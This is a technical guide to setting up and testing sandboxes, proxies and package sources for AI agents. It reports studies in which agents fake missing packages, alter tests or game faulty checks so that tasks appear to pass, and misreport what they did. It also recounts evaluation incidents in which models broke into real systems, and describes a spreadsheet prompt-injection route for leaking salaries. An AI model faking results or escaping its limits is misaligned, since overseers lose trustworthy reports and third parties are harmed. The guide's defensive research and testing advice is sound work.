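Java's certificate messages can mislead. In *Gradle plugins not able to resolve plugins dependencies*, Gradle's output included a possible "SSL misconfiguration", but the next line was a network-unreachable error, and curl worked. The user in *Mendix not using Proxy settings in gradle.properties* got an explicit certificate error, `PKIX path building failed`, and attributed it to a tool that wasn't using the proxy. That may be right, but it can't be the full explanation, because Java raises this error after receiving a certificate it doesn't trust, so something must have answered the connection.

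### Telling a refusal from a fault

If a proxy refuses a host on purpose, the operator has to decide whether the program should reach that host. If the proxy is broken, somebody has to repair it, and the rules don't need to change. An operator who mistakes an outage for a deliberate refusal may add hosts to the allowlist, which doesn't fix the outage and leaves the sandbox more open afterward, or may spend a day rewriting a correct program.

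#### An outage that looked like a rule

In spring 2026, users of OpenAI's hosted shell tool, which runs a model's commands in a container, found that they couldn't reach hosts on their own allowlists. *Hosted Shell container cannot clone from github.com* reports that `git clone` failed to connect to a proxy on port 8080, even though the user had allowed `github.com`. The agent's command had turned off git's certificate check, but this made no difference because the connection never reached GitHub.

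In a second thread, *Responses API Outage*, other users first suggested checking the allowlist for unsaved entries and stray `http` prefixes. On 27 April, one user tested six hosts more systematically, with and without the allowlist and with and without the proxy.

| Network setting | curl with its normal settings | curl told to ignore the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | exit code 7, could not connect to the proxy | exit code 6, could not resolve host |
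| Network disabled | exit code 6 | exit code 6 |

All six hosts gave the same results, so no rule about a particular host could be responsible. A working proxy would also have sent back a refusal, and this one sent nothing. The container had no other way to reach the internet, because its only route led to the local network and its name server resolved only internal names. This explains the right-hand column and why the suggested workaround, bypassing the proxy, couldn't work in this container.

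OpenAI reproduced the problem and announced a fix. When the user tested again on 4 May, `github.com` and `raw.githubusercontent.com` worked. The user's own server returned a 403 error because the request had no login, which meant the request had reached the server. Only `api.github.com` still failed to connect, although it was on the allowlist. OpenAI referred the user to its support desk.

#### What to look for

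The proxy's log is the best evidence. If it shows a refusal, a rule stopped the request. If it shows the proxy let the request through, the problem is somewhere beyond the proxy. If there is no entry, the request never arrived, which suggests that the tool is ignoring the proxy or the proxy is down.

For GitHub's agentic workflows, the command `gh aw logs` lists each blocked domain with the number of requests and the allowlist entry that would permit it, according to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* (undated). An operator should still check whether the program needs the host before adding the entry.

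An operator who doesn't have the log may still find the reason in the response. The documentation of OpenAI's proxy for Codex, *codex-network-proxy* (2026), describes a 403 response with an `x-proxy-error` header. The header's value shows whether the host was missing from the allowlist, the host was on the blocklist, or the method was forbidden. Most package managers don't print this header, so the operator has to repeat the request with `curl -v` to see it. Other proxies deliberately give no reason. cli-guard's *egress-demo / denied* describes a plain 403 that keeps hostile code from learning that a filter is there. Only the log records the decision in that case.

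It can be hard to tell whether a 403 came from a website or from the sandbox's own proxy. In *Production service returning 403 "host_not_allowed" from outside my home network*, bethanyrussell asked the hosting company Railway why it was blocking visitors to a website. A request from a sandbox had returned "Host not in allowlist", but the response lacked the headers that Railway normally adds, and a Railway employee could open the site, so the sandbox's proxy probably sent the refusal. That doesn't explain why the site was also unreachable from a phone, and nobody in the thread established the cause. It is worth trying the same address from outside the sandbox and comparing the headers before complaining to a website's owner.

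Claude Code's GitHub proxy gives clear reasons, at least to someone who reads past the number. In November 2026, a request for a repository not attached to the session got a 403 with a message that GitHub access to it was not enabled. Commands such as `gh pr` got a different one, because they use GitHub's GraphQL interface, which the proxy blocks even if the user supplies a valid token. The message names a command to use instead. The proxy also refuses to push tags or delete branches. (It no longer limits pushes to the session's working branch, as it did in July, so an operator who relied on that limit now has to protect branches on GitHub.)

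Two reports about Cursor show that a blocked network and a sandbox bug can cause similar symptoms. In *Sandbox Network access*, a build couldn't reach Google's font server. The reply was that the sandbox blocks the network by default, so the user had to change a setting. In *Agent-shell sandbox DNS resolution broken*, the user had granted full network access, but a bug made every tool fail with "Could not resolve host". The file that should have specified the name server was a link to a directory that the sandbox didn't include.

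According to OpenAI, when Codex runs on a user's own machine, the allowlist has no effect while network access is off. An operator who fills in the list but forgets to turn on network access will see requests to every host fail, much as in an outage.

`ping` is a poor test of whether a sandbox can reach a package index. Docker's *Policies* (undated) says that its sandboxes block ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses, so `ping pypi.org` fails even when pip works.

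### Memory, disk and time

When a program uses too much memory, Linux usually kills it before Python can print a traceback. The only sign may be the word "Killed" or exit code 137. A quick estimate often shows whether memory is a plausible cause. For example, a table with 100 million rows and eight columns of ordinary decimal numbers takes 6.4 GB (100 million rows × 8 columns × 8 bytes), even before pandas makes any copies. That is more than the 5 GiB in the container for Anthropic's code execution tool. The `free` command can be misleading because in many containers it shows the host's memory, not the container's limit.

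Installations can also run out of memory, especially when they compile code on several processors at once. Compiling with fewer parallel jobs is slower but may fit in the available memory.

An installation can fill the disk even if the finished package would fit, because pip also needs room for the download and temporary files. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, is a typical cause because its usual Linux version includes several gigabytes of code for graphics processors. A smaller version is available from `download.pytorch.org`, but the operator may have to allow that host separately. If `df -h` shows free space and the error persists, `df -i` may show that the disk has reached its maximum number of files, which can happen with a large JavaScript project.

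Time limits are harder to recognise. Anthropic's code execution tool returns a specific error, `execution_time_exceeded`, when a call takes too long. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, however, Claude waits two minutes for a command by default, or up to ten if it asks for more time. Claude Code then moves most unfinished commands to the background, where they can run for another 30 minutes. If an agent starts its program while a package is still installing in the background, it may get a `ModuleNotFoundError`.

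If a setup script takes longer than about five minutes, Anthropic doesn't save the result, so later sessions must run it again. A script that ends with an error can prevent the session from starting. Anthropic suggests adding `|| true` to nonessential commands so the session can still start, but this also hides the failure, and you find out that a package is missing only when a program tries to import it.

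### Files, services and credentials

Vangala and colleagues found wrong file paths among the coding mistakes in failed projects. A model given only the name `sales.csv` has to guess the folder. Running `pwd` and `ls` is a quick way to find it, and giving the model the correct path is usually better than moving the file.

A missing file can also be in another sandbox. Each request to Anthropic's code execution tool gets a new container unless the developer passes the previous container's ID, so a file from the last request may seem to be gone. If the developer also gives Claude a command line on another machine, Claude sometimes acts as if the two environments shared files. Anthropic recommends explaining in the prompt that they don't. The code execution tool returns only files at the top level of the directory in `$OUTPUT_DIR`, so a chart saved elsewhere in the container doesn't reach the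 user.

#### Services that are installed but not running

The PostgreSQL and Redis databases are installed in Claude Code's cloud sessions but don't start automatically. A program that needs one fails with "Connection refused" if it isn't running. The address in the message is `localhost`, the machine itself, so the allowlist isn't the cause, although the error looks like a network block. Running `service postgresql start` fixes this for PostgreSQL. Starting the database in the setup script doesn't work because Anthropic's saved copy includes files but not running programs.

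#### Credentials that exist only at one stage

By November 2026, Anthropic had added the secrets store that these environments lacked in July. A proxy adds each stored key to requests for the hosts the operator has listed, much as the GitHub proxy adds GitHub tokens. The proxy for stored keys isn't connected until Claude Code starts, so requests from the setup script don't get the keys. Ordinary environment variables aren't set while the setup script runs either.

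In Codex cloud, by contrast, only the setup script gets the secrets. A script that installs from a private registry may therefore work in one product and fail with a login error in the other, even if the script and the key are correct. In Claude Code, such an installation probably belongs in a session-start hook, which runs after Claude Code has started.

#### Downloads on first use

Some libraries install and import without trouble but download data the first time a program uses them. A language library may need word lists, and a machine-learning library may need a model's weights, which can take up gigabytes. If the sandbox blocks the download, the program fails even though every package it needs is installed.

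Whether the download works depends on where the data is hosted. NLTK, a text-processing library, gets its data from `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which is on Anthropic's default allowlist. The transformers library gets model weights from `huggingface.co`, which was not on the July 2026 list, although PyPI was. So `pip install transformers` would have succeeded in a default session, but loading a model would have failed. spaCy, another text-processing library, stores its models as release files in a GitHub repository. In July, the GitHub proxy blocked release files from any repository not attached to the session. Playwright, which controls web browsers for testing, downloads the browsers separately, and GitHub's agentic workflows have an allowlist entry specifically for those downloads.

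The best remedy is to download the data while building the image. The operator should do this as the user who will run the programs, or set the cache directory explicitly. Otherwise the files may end up in the administrator's home directory, and the library will try to download them again. For transformers, setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` makes loading a missing model fail immediately instead of after repeated network attempts.

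### Testing a fix in the right session

A correct fix can appear to fail because the sandbox hasn't applied it yet. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a change to the network rules reaches running sessions within about a minute. A changed environment variable takes effect only when the session's machine restarts after a pause. A changed setup script normally takes effect only in new sessions.

The project's own scripts can cause the same confusion. Anthropic's sample script for installing packages at the start of a session skips `npm install` if the manifest, the lock file and the script itself are unchanged. Correcting the registry address in `.npmrc` changes none of these, so the script keeps the old packages until somebody adds `.npmrc` to the list of files it checks.

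## What the model does when a package is missing, and what to tell it

An agent may find a package missing when nobody is watching, and its response affects whether anyone can trust the result. It can install the package, use a different one, write the function itself, skip the step, use a stand-in, or report that it can't do the task. A stand-in is code that has the missing package's name and functions but not its real behaviour.

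| Response | When the result is sound | How it can go wrong without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Install the package | The package and version are the ones the code needs | Another version has different default settings |
| Switch to a package that is present | Both packages calculate the same thing | pandas and NumPy use different default formulas for standard deviation |
| Write the function from the standard library | The function is simple and gives the right answer on a known case | Code that splits a table at every comma breaks a company name such as "Smith, Ltd" |
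| Skip the step | The step doesn't affect the result, as with a progress bar | A yearly total leaves out one month |
| Put in a stand-in | A test needs a fake service, and the user knows it is fake | Invented output looks like real output |
| Report that the task can't be done | No permitted source has the package, and nothing else will do | The agent gives up too soon |

The pandas library needs a package called openpyxl to read modern Excel files. Suppose a program adds up twelve monthly sales files, one of them an Excel file, and skips any file it can't read. Without openpyxl, it leaves out that month and prints a plausible total for the other eleven.

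### A caught import error that changes the answer

Python lets a program catch an import error and continue, so the model can write a substitute for a missing package into the code from the start. The program below looks for unusual readings, meaning those more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

```python
readings = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10]

try:
    from numpy import std
except ImportError:
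    from statistics import stdev as std

mean = sum(readings) / len(readings)
limit = 1.5 * std(readings)
print([r for r in readings if abs(r - mean) > limit])
```

In a sandbox with NumPy, it prints `[1, 10]`. Without NumPy, it prints an empty list. Both runs end normally.

The mean is 5.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 82.5. NumPy's `std` divides that sum by 10, the number of readings, and takes the square root, which gives 2.87. The standard library's `stdev` divides by 9 instead and gives 3.03. The limit is therefore 4.31 with NumPy and 4.54 with `stdev`. The readings 1 and 10 are each 4.5 from the mean, so they count as unusual only with NumPy.

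Dividing by the number of readings suits a complete set, and dividing by one less is usual for a sample from a larger set. But here the program's formula depends on which packages are in the image, and the output doesn't show which formula was used. An agent that switches from pandas to NumPy can cause the same kind of error, because only pandas divides by one less by default. With 1,000 readings the two results differ by only about 0.05%, so a trial on a large file could easily fail to reveal the problem.

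Here `pstdev` would have matched NumPy. It is generally safer to let the import fail, or at least to have the program print which function it used.

### What happens when models can install packages

Cheng and colleagues built a bare sandbox, LLM-in-Sandbox, and told models in the prompt to feel free to install packages. They counted how often the models used outside resources, which included both installations and web requests. The six stronger models did so in 6.2% of their turns, averaged over all subjects. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did so in only 0.8%, although it took nearly twice as many turns. It scored 49.3% in chemistry with the sandbox and 56.4% without it.

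After training in the sandbox on general reading tasks, Qwen3-4B used outside resources in 4.1% of its turns, needed 7 turns instead of the 24 it needed before, and scored 63.3% in chemistry. An operator may therefore gain little by allowing installations for a small model without this training, although these scores reflect the whole sandbox, not just the ability to install packages.

#### Large packages and small memory limits

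A model that starts by installing every package it might need can use up the sandbox's memory before it writes any code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes this on `bn-fit-modify`, a statistics task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Some models began by installing pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This worked under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the container ran out of memory during the installation. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with the standard library, which needs far less memory.

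Anthropic measured the overall effect by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources for the task, and the loosest had no limit. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

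The success rate hardly changed up to three times the recommended resource limit, since most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, it rose by almost four percentage points, while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. Anthropic attributes the additional gain to approaches that need more resources, such as installing large packages. Success was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

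These settings differed in more than memory. In a separate test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, Anthropic changed only the memory. Increasing it fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. For an operator, the easiest improvement is probably to guarantee each container a certain amount of memory and set the limit at which the system kills it somewhat higher, so that a brief peak during an installation does no harm.

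#### Installations that never get finished

In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it solved 52.6% of them. Of its commands that managed packages, services or settings, 12.5% failed. When the agent tried to recover from an error, it succeeded about 80% of the time, though the same DeepSeek model judged whether it had succeeded.

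Almost no commands failed because of bad syntax, a missing program or a wrong path. This is surprisingly few, but the rule that detected such failures searched only the commands' error stream, so it may have missed some.

The agent checked its work near the end in only 29.5% of tasks. On `magsac-install`, a package installation task, 38.5% of its setup commands failed. It kept trying to build the package but never tried to import it before stopping, and the benchmark's check then failed with `No module named 'pymagsac'`.

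A successful import may not be enough either. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) describes two agents setting up a computer-vision project that needed mmcv, a package with compiled parts. `import mmcv` worked, but the project's training code used `mmcv.ops`, whose compiled file was missing. Both agents used much of their budget without fixing it. Installing more packages couldn't help, because the project needed a build of mmcv that matched the other libraries. An agent should therefore test the exact import the program uses.

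### Stand-ins for packages that the agent can't get

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* tested what agents do when no honest solution exists. Each project needed a package the agent couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a company server the sandbox couldn't reach. The project's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests.

In the first runs, agents built on several different models tried to install the missing package, failed, and wrote a stand-in almost every time. The two setup systems under study, Repo2Run and SetupX, reported success.

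When the researcher removed parts of three real open-source projects, SetupX recovered the correct code from public sources instead of inventing it. In a fourth project, a test needed a secret key that SetupX couldn't find, so SetupX made one up, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test to expect the matching result.

*Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (2025) reports a similar case. A model was supposed to copy the necessary parts of a project into one file, but it added a mock version of the project's package so the imports would work.

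Agents are better at admitting they can't finish other kinds of task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, such as handling documents or booking travel. In each pair, one task was possible, and the agent should have declined the other or asked a question. When the obstacle was a missing tool, the models handled both tasks correctly in 67% of pairs on average (range 38% to 97%). When a tool failed partway through, the average was about 56%. These agents probably did better because they had a fixed set of tools, whereas an agent with a command line can write whatever is missing.

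Across all the tasks that agents should have declined, they failed in 17.8% of runs by stopping without explaining the problem. In another 2.6%, they carried out the action and then claimed they hadn't.

### Two execution environments

A package can also seem missing because Claude confuses Anthropic's code execution tool with a command line on the developer's machine. It might run `pip install` on the developer's machine, fail to import the package in Anthropic's container, and conclude that the installation went wrong.

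The second environment can appear without the developer asking for it. Anthropic noted in November 2026 that the current web search and web fetch tools turn on code execution automatically. It suggests prompting Claude to use the code execution tool for general computation and the developer's tools for local files, and to pass results between them explicitly. A separate package list for each environment would be a sensible addition.

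### Rules and reporting channels that researchers have tested

Telling an agent not to write stand-ins for missing packages makes it do so less often but doesn't prevent it. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote one in all 16 runs without such a rule, and in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in SetupX's prompt. The same rule in the project's documentation made little difference (21 of 24 runs with it, 24 of 24 without), partly because many agents never opened the file. One agent quoted the rule and then decided that its fake package was merely "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

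The researcher then built a simpler agent and tried several measures on two impossible projects. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent made the tests pass dishonestly.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule or reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A written policy against gaming tests | 16 | 16 |
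| That policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also names stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| The longer policy and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

With only the direct rule, Qwen mostly stopped cheating, but 13 of its runs reached the 60-step limit without finishing. Once it had the tool and a report ended the run, 15 of its 16 runs ended with a report. The agents also set up a third project, where setup was possible, in every run and never falsely reported a problem there.

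The same combination worked less well when the researcher added it to existing systems. SetupX stopped writing stand-ins only when reporting was a tool call like every other action. Repo2Run also needed a new prompt, because the old one reminded the agent after every step to get the tests to pass. All of this comes from a student project with two models and few runs, so the exact counts are less reliable than the pattern.

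In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, a larger study of a related problem, Gomez (2026) found a similar pattern. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic checks, and the models cheated in 23.6% of runs. A short instruction in the prompt reduced this to 16.9%, a reporting tool to 15.0%, a written policy to 9.7%, and the tool and policy together to 5.3%. The models solved about as many problems with the tool and policy together as with neither, and 153 of their 154 reports named the real fault.

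Gomez also found that models often notice a problem but don't report it in their answer. Their reasoning or code comments mentioned a fault in 44.3% of runs, but the submitted answer did so in only 11.8%. This is a good reason to ask explicitly that the answer mention any faults.

The measures work better on some models than others. With the measures combined, only two Gemini models still cheated, and one of them cheated more than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. The percentages are for faulty checks and may not apply to missing packages, which are a different problem.

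#### When writing a replacement is allowed

The tested rule forbids the agent from reimplementing a missing package. That suits an existing project, whose tests are supposed to run against the real package. It would be too strict for a new program, where a few lines of code using the standard library may be the best solution, as they were on `bn-fit-modify` under tight memory limits. For new programs, the operator can allow replacements but require the agent to disclose them.

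A rule in the prompt can't replace a technical limit. Anthropic has reported that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish a user's task.

### Advice that still needs testing

Wang and colleagues showed that exact package versions in the prompt help models write code that installs. The rest of the advice below rests on reasoning and on what developers have learned from building agents. An operator might put something like this in the prompt, followed by the package list:

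> This sandbox runs Python 3.11 with 5 GiB of memory. It can install packages from the company mirror and cannot reach any other host. If the mirror refuses a package you need, call `request_package` with its name and your reason. Do not write a fake version of it. If you use a different package or method from the one the task names, say so in your answer and explain how the result could differ. After three failed attempts to install a package, stop and report what you tried.

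#### Saying whether a refusal is deliberate

An agent that can't tell whether a package is blocked or the mirror is down may retry a request that will never succeed, or give up on one that would have worked a minute later. For a blocked package, the message could be: "This sandbox does not allow xgboost. Retrying or using another source will not help. Call `request_package` to ask for it." For an outage, it could be: "The mirror is not responding. Wait one minute and try once more."

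The message shouldn't recommend something the agent can't do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns that hints about unavailable tools lead agents into loops of errors. Libraries often give such hints. When openpyxl is missing, for example, pandas suggests installing it with pip or conda, which won't work in a sandbox with no package source. A sentence in the prompt can tell the model to ignore these suggestions.

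Agents may also distrust instructions that first appear in an error. In one test in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a project's code raised an `ImportError` with an instruction to install `data-utils`, a real but unrelated package. Every agent refused in every run, partly because neither the manifest nor the README listed the package. That caution is welcome, but it could make an agent ignore an operator's genuine message. Describing `request_package` in the prompt should make that message more credible.

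An operator whose proxy deliberately gives no reason for refused hosts can still have the mirror explain refused packages.

#### Giving the agent a way to ask and a way to stop

An agent's package requests should go through the usual approval process for new packages. If no one will answer during the run, the tool should report this immediately so that the agent can use a sound alternative or stop.

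In Cheng and colleagues' sandbox, an agent called `finish` both when it had completed the task and when it could go no further, and the command had no field for an explanation. An operator can also add one field for the outcome and another for any substitutions.

Three attempts per package is a reasonable cap, because most of the repairs Vangala and Malik recorded took one to three rounds. C++ projects may need more. A model that reaches the cap should report the failure, or the operator will get runs like Qwen's, which ended at the step limit with no explanation.

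The agent may not report a substitution, so the program should also record the name and version of each package it uses for a calculation. A fake package can have a convincing version number, but the mirror's log will show no download of it. If the image didn't include the package either, the agent probably wrote it.

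## Testing a complete configuration and watching it in use

An operator has to choose network rules, an isolation boundary and a package source together, because a gap in one can make the others ineffective. The right combination depends on what the programs need and what a malicious program could steal.

### A data-analysis service for confidential files

Suppose accountants at several companies upload payroll spreadsheets, which an attacker would want, and a model answers their questions about the data by writing Python programs. The packages it needs are easy to predict, since nearly every program reads a table, calculates something and draws a chart.

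| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network | None | A program that goes wrong can't send salaries anywhere |
| Isolation boundary | A new small virtual machine for each conversation | Competing companies' files are on the same servers |
| Package source | The image only | The import logs already show what the programs need |
| Pins | A lock file with hashes, renewed monthly | The same spreadsheet should give the same answer next week |
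| Credentials | None | The service copies files in and results out, so programs never need to log in |

Data can still leave the sandbox through the results. A spreadsheet could contain a hidden instruction that makes the model write its report as a web page, with salaries embedded in the address of an image. When the accountant opened the page, their browser would request that address from outside the sandbox. Returning charts as PNG files avoids this. The chat window poses the same risk if it loads images from addresses in the model's reply.

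### A coding agent for unfamiliar repositories

Suppose an agent has to build repositories it has never seen and run their tests. Nobody can list the packages in advance, and some of the code may be hostile.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The operator's mirror and the code host, through an egress proxy | The packages are unpredictable, but most come from a few registries |
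| Isolation boundary | A new small virtual machine for each task | Builds often need root and run strangers' code |
| Package source | A mirror with approved packages plus the versions in the repository's lock file, all at least seven days old | An approved list alone would stop most builds |
| Pins | The repository's own lock file, installed strictly | The agent should test the versions that the developers use |
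| Credentials | None inside; a proxy adds a token for one repository and one branch | Any build script could read a token stored in the machine |

A script outside the sandbox should read the lock file before the agent starts, because otherwise the agent could approve a package by adding it to the file. If a repository has no lock file, the operator can create one in a throwaway sandbox, since resolving dependencies can run package code.

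A hostile repository can still list malicious packages in its lock file. The seven-day wait and a malware database will catch some of them, and the rest will run on a machine that contains little except the repository. Blocking install scripts helps less than usual, because the agent runs the packages' code a few minutes later when it runs the project's tests.

Maintaining a separate package list for each task takes some engineering. A smaller operator could instead let the mirror serve everything older than seven days, but this would admit bait like the PromptMink package, which had been public for months.

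In Claude Code's cloud sessions, an operator can approximate these network rules with a custom allowlist. As of July 2026, though, administrators could not apply one allowlist to every member's environments. A shared environment appears in the menu alongside each member's own, so a member can still choose a personal environment with full internet access. The tests below cover only the environment in which they run.

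### Actions that must succeed and actions that must fail

An acceptance test runs a fixed set of actions in the finished sandbox and compares the results with what the operator intended.

| Action | Data-analysis service | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Import each promised package and call a function from it | succeeds | succeeds |
| Read an input file and write a result | succeeds | succeeds |
| Install an approved package from the mirror | fails | succeeds |
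| Build and test a small repository that is known to work | not needed | succeeds |
| Install an unapproved package from the mirror | fails | fails |
| Install an approved package directly from `pypi.org` | fails | fails |
| Install a version that came out yesterday | fails | fails |
| Contact an unlisted host, with and without the proxy settings | fails | fails |
| Contact the internal address that gives cloud machines their credentials | fails | fails |
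| Find a dummy credential planted outside the sandbox | fails | fails |
| Read a file left by an earlier session | fails | fails |
| Change an entry in the log | fails | fails |
| Push to the repository's main branch | fails | fails |

The first row includes a function call because an import can succeed while something the package needs is missing, as with pandas and tabulate.

An action can also fail for a reason unrelated to the rule being tested. For example, a request to an unlisted host fails if curl isn't installed or the address has a typo, and the operator may then think a broken rule works. It helps to run the same command outside the sandbox first, where it should succeed. If the sandbox has a proxy, its log should show the refusal when the command is run inside.

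#### The dummy credential

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists places where an agent with a command line can find secrets, including configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs and `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about running processes. The operator can test for leaks by putting a fake key with unusual text, such as `DUMMY-4821`, in each place outside the sandbox that would hold a real one, then searching for that text from inside.

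The search can match its own command, because `/proc` includes the commands of running processes. Writing the pattern as `[D]UMMY-4821` avoids this, since it matches the key but not the text of the command.

To test a proxy that adds credentials to requests, the operator can give it a dummy key and send a request from the sandbox to a test server. The server should receive the key even though nothing in the sandbox can read it. The server's reply must not include the key, or the sandbox will receive it.

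### Running the tests from inside

A test from the operator's terminal is weak evidence of what the model's program can do. For example, GitHub's firewall for Copilot doesn't cover setup steps, so a test run during setup could reach a host that the agent can't. OpenShell limits which destinations each program can reach, so a successful download by pip doesn't show that a Python script can reach the same host.

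Tests should run as the same user as the model's program, with the same interpreter and environment variables, and start through the same tool. A test run as root can read files that an ordinary user can't, so it may find the dummy credential when the model's program wouldn't, or import a package from a directory that the program can't open. The tests should also cover every other tool the agent has, such as web search and connectors, because these often bypass the sandbox's network.

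Users have no direct command line in Claude Code's cloud sessions, so Claude has to run the tests. The operator can put a test script in the repository, ask Claude to run it and save the full output, and then read that output instead of Claude's summary.

A mistaken belief about the network can last for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines at an outside partner that had live internet access, although both companies thought they were offline and the prompts told the models so. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dates to April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs. Trying to reach an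 outside host from those machines before the first run would probably have exposed the mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the company's testing partners to verify a sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It also advises them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. This is sensible for any sandbox. A prompt that tells the model it can't reach other hosts should also tell it not to try, in case the claim is wrong.

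The full test can run after every change to the image, the network rules or the product's version. A shorter test that checks the imports, one unlisted host and the dummy credential takes little time and can run at the start of each session.

### What to log

For each session, the operator needs a log of the starting image, the hosts requested, and the packages installed, with their versions and hashes. The log should also include every refusal by the proxy or the mirror, and the command or program that caused it if the product records that.

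The proxy and the mirror should write these records outside the sandbox, where the model's program can't change them. The output of `pip list` is useful for comparison, but a program could falsify it. For preinstalled packages, the operator can save each image's lock file once and look it up by the image's ID. Full web addresses sometimes contain passwords or private data, so it is safer to record only the host and package name.

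Operators need to keep logs for months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. An operator who deleted logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs from when the tip was sent.

Anthropic says the security proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions logs requested hostnames. An entry for `github.com` shows that a session requested that host, but not which repository it used or whether it uploaded anything. Connector traffic bypasses the session's network, so it presumably doesn't appear in the log. A log with only familiar hosts is therefore weak evidence that no data left the sandbox.

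### Reading a refusal

GitHub's sample firewall log for its agentic workflows shows two blocked hosts, `registry.npmjs.org` with three requests and `pypi.org` with two. Beside each host is a suggested allowlist entry that would permit it, `node` for npm and `python` for PyPI.

Suppose the repository contains only Python code. The requests to PyPI probably show a missing permission, because the agent can't install the project's packages without it. The requests to npm are harder to explain. The agent may have copied a command like `npx react-codeshift` from a skill file, in which case blocking them was correct. The suggestion in the log is the same whether or not a request should be allowed, since it depends only on the host. The number of requests doesn't help much in telling these cases apart, because package managers retry.

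The command usually answers the question, and Copilot's pull-request warnings include it. The operator can then consider whether the task needs the request. If it does, adding the package to the mirror or the image is often better than allowing network access to the host.

An operator who adds every refused host to the allowlist will end up allowing every host that any program has tried to reach, including attackers' servers. Some of these have addresses that look harmless, and someone skimming a log could easily have approved the `sentry` address that codexui-android used.

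GitHub, like NVIDIA, advises operators to start with a short list of allowed hosts and extend it based on which requests are refused. This works if a person finds out what each refused request was for. GitHub says its firewall also logs the traffic it allows. That traffic is worth sampling because a program that steals data through an allowed host causes no refusals.

### Three measures

Suppose the coding agent receives 400 tasks in a week, and the proxy and the mirror record 150 refusals.

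- First-attempt success is the share of tasks in which the first build and test run finishes without changes to the code or the sandbox. If 332 tasks do, it is 332 / 400 = 83%.
- The share of mistaken refusals is the number of refused requests that the operator should have allowed, divided by all the refused requests that somebody reviewed. Repeated requests for the same thing in one session count once. If the 150 refusals come from 50 separate requests and 12 of those were mistaken, the share is 12 / 50 = 24%.
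- Withdrawal time runs from the first warning about a bad package until no cached image contains it.

The operator should sort the other 68 tasks by cause before changing anything, because adding packages won't fix a bug in the code. Someone should also check a sample of the 332, since an agent that wrote a stand-in for a missing package will appear to have succeeded.

With only 50 refused requests, the true share of mistaken refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, so a rise to 30% the next week may be chance. The operator could also reduce the share to zero by allowing everything, so it is useful only alongside checks that the actions that must fail still do.

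For the third measure, suppose a warning arrives at 9:00 on Monday and ten cached images contain the package. The operator blocks it in the mirror at 9:20, replaces nine images at 11:00, and finds the tenth at 15:00 on Tuesday. Withdrawal took 30 hours. The average over the ten images is only 4.8 hours, so reporting just the average would hide the delay on the tenth. If 100 sessions a day start from that image, about 125 started with the bad package after the warning.

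Sessions that began earlier can also keep the package. As of July 2026, resuming a Claude Code cloud session didn't run the setup script again, and archiving an environment didn't stop the sessions running in it. The operator has to find those sessions in the log and end them separately. Commits that Claude makes in a cloud session normally include a link to the session, so a reviewer can trace what an affected session changed, but malicious code that makes its own commits could leave the link out.

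The operator can put a harmless test package in several images, tell the staff that it is malicious, and time how long they take to remove it. This drill gives a more accurate figure than an estimate would.

### How this compares with official guidance

The closest official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, says it released the guidance on 1 May with the Directorate and other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

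The agencies warn that loading new packages at runtime increases agents' exposure to untrusted code. They recommend an approved list of tools and versions, a registry of trusted components, credentials that expire when the job is done, and isolation that stops agents from writing to logs. They also refer operators to CISA's advice on software bills of materials, which list a piece of software's components. An image's lock file provides much of that list but leaves out system libraries such as libzbar0.

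Parts of the guidance fit less well. The agencies want components to be up to date, which conflicts with a minimum release age unless security fixes are exempt. They also list network egress among the actions that may need a person's approval. A coding agent can make hundreds of downloads in one build, so approving each host or package once is more practical than approving every download.

The conflict is greater for the payroll service, because *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also advises organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An operator could fairly reply that a model writing calculations in a sealed machine, for an accountant who reads the answer, has far less freedom than the agents that worry these agencies. But the payroll figures could still be wrong, and the operator should have someone explicitly accept that risk.

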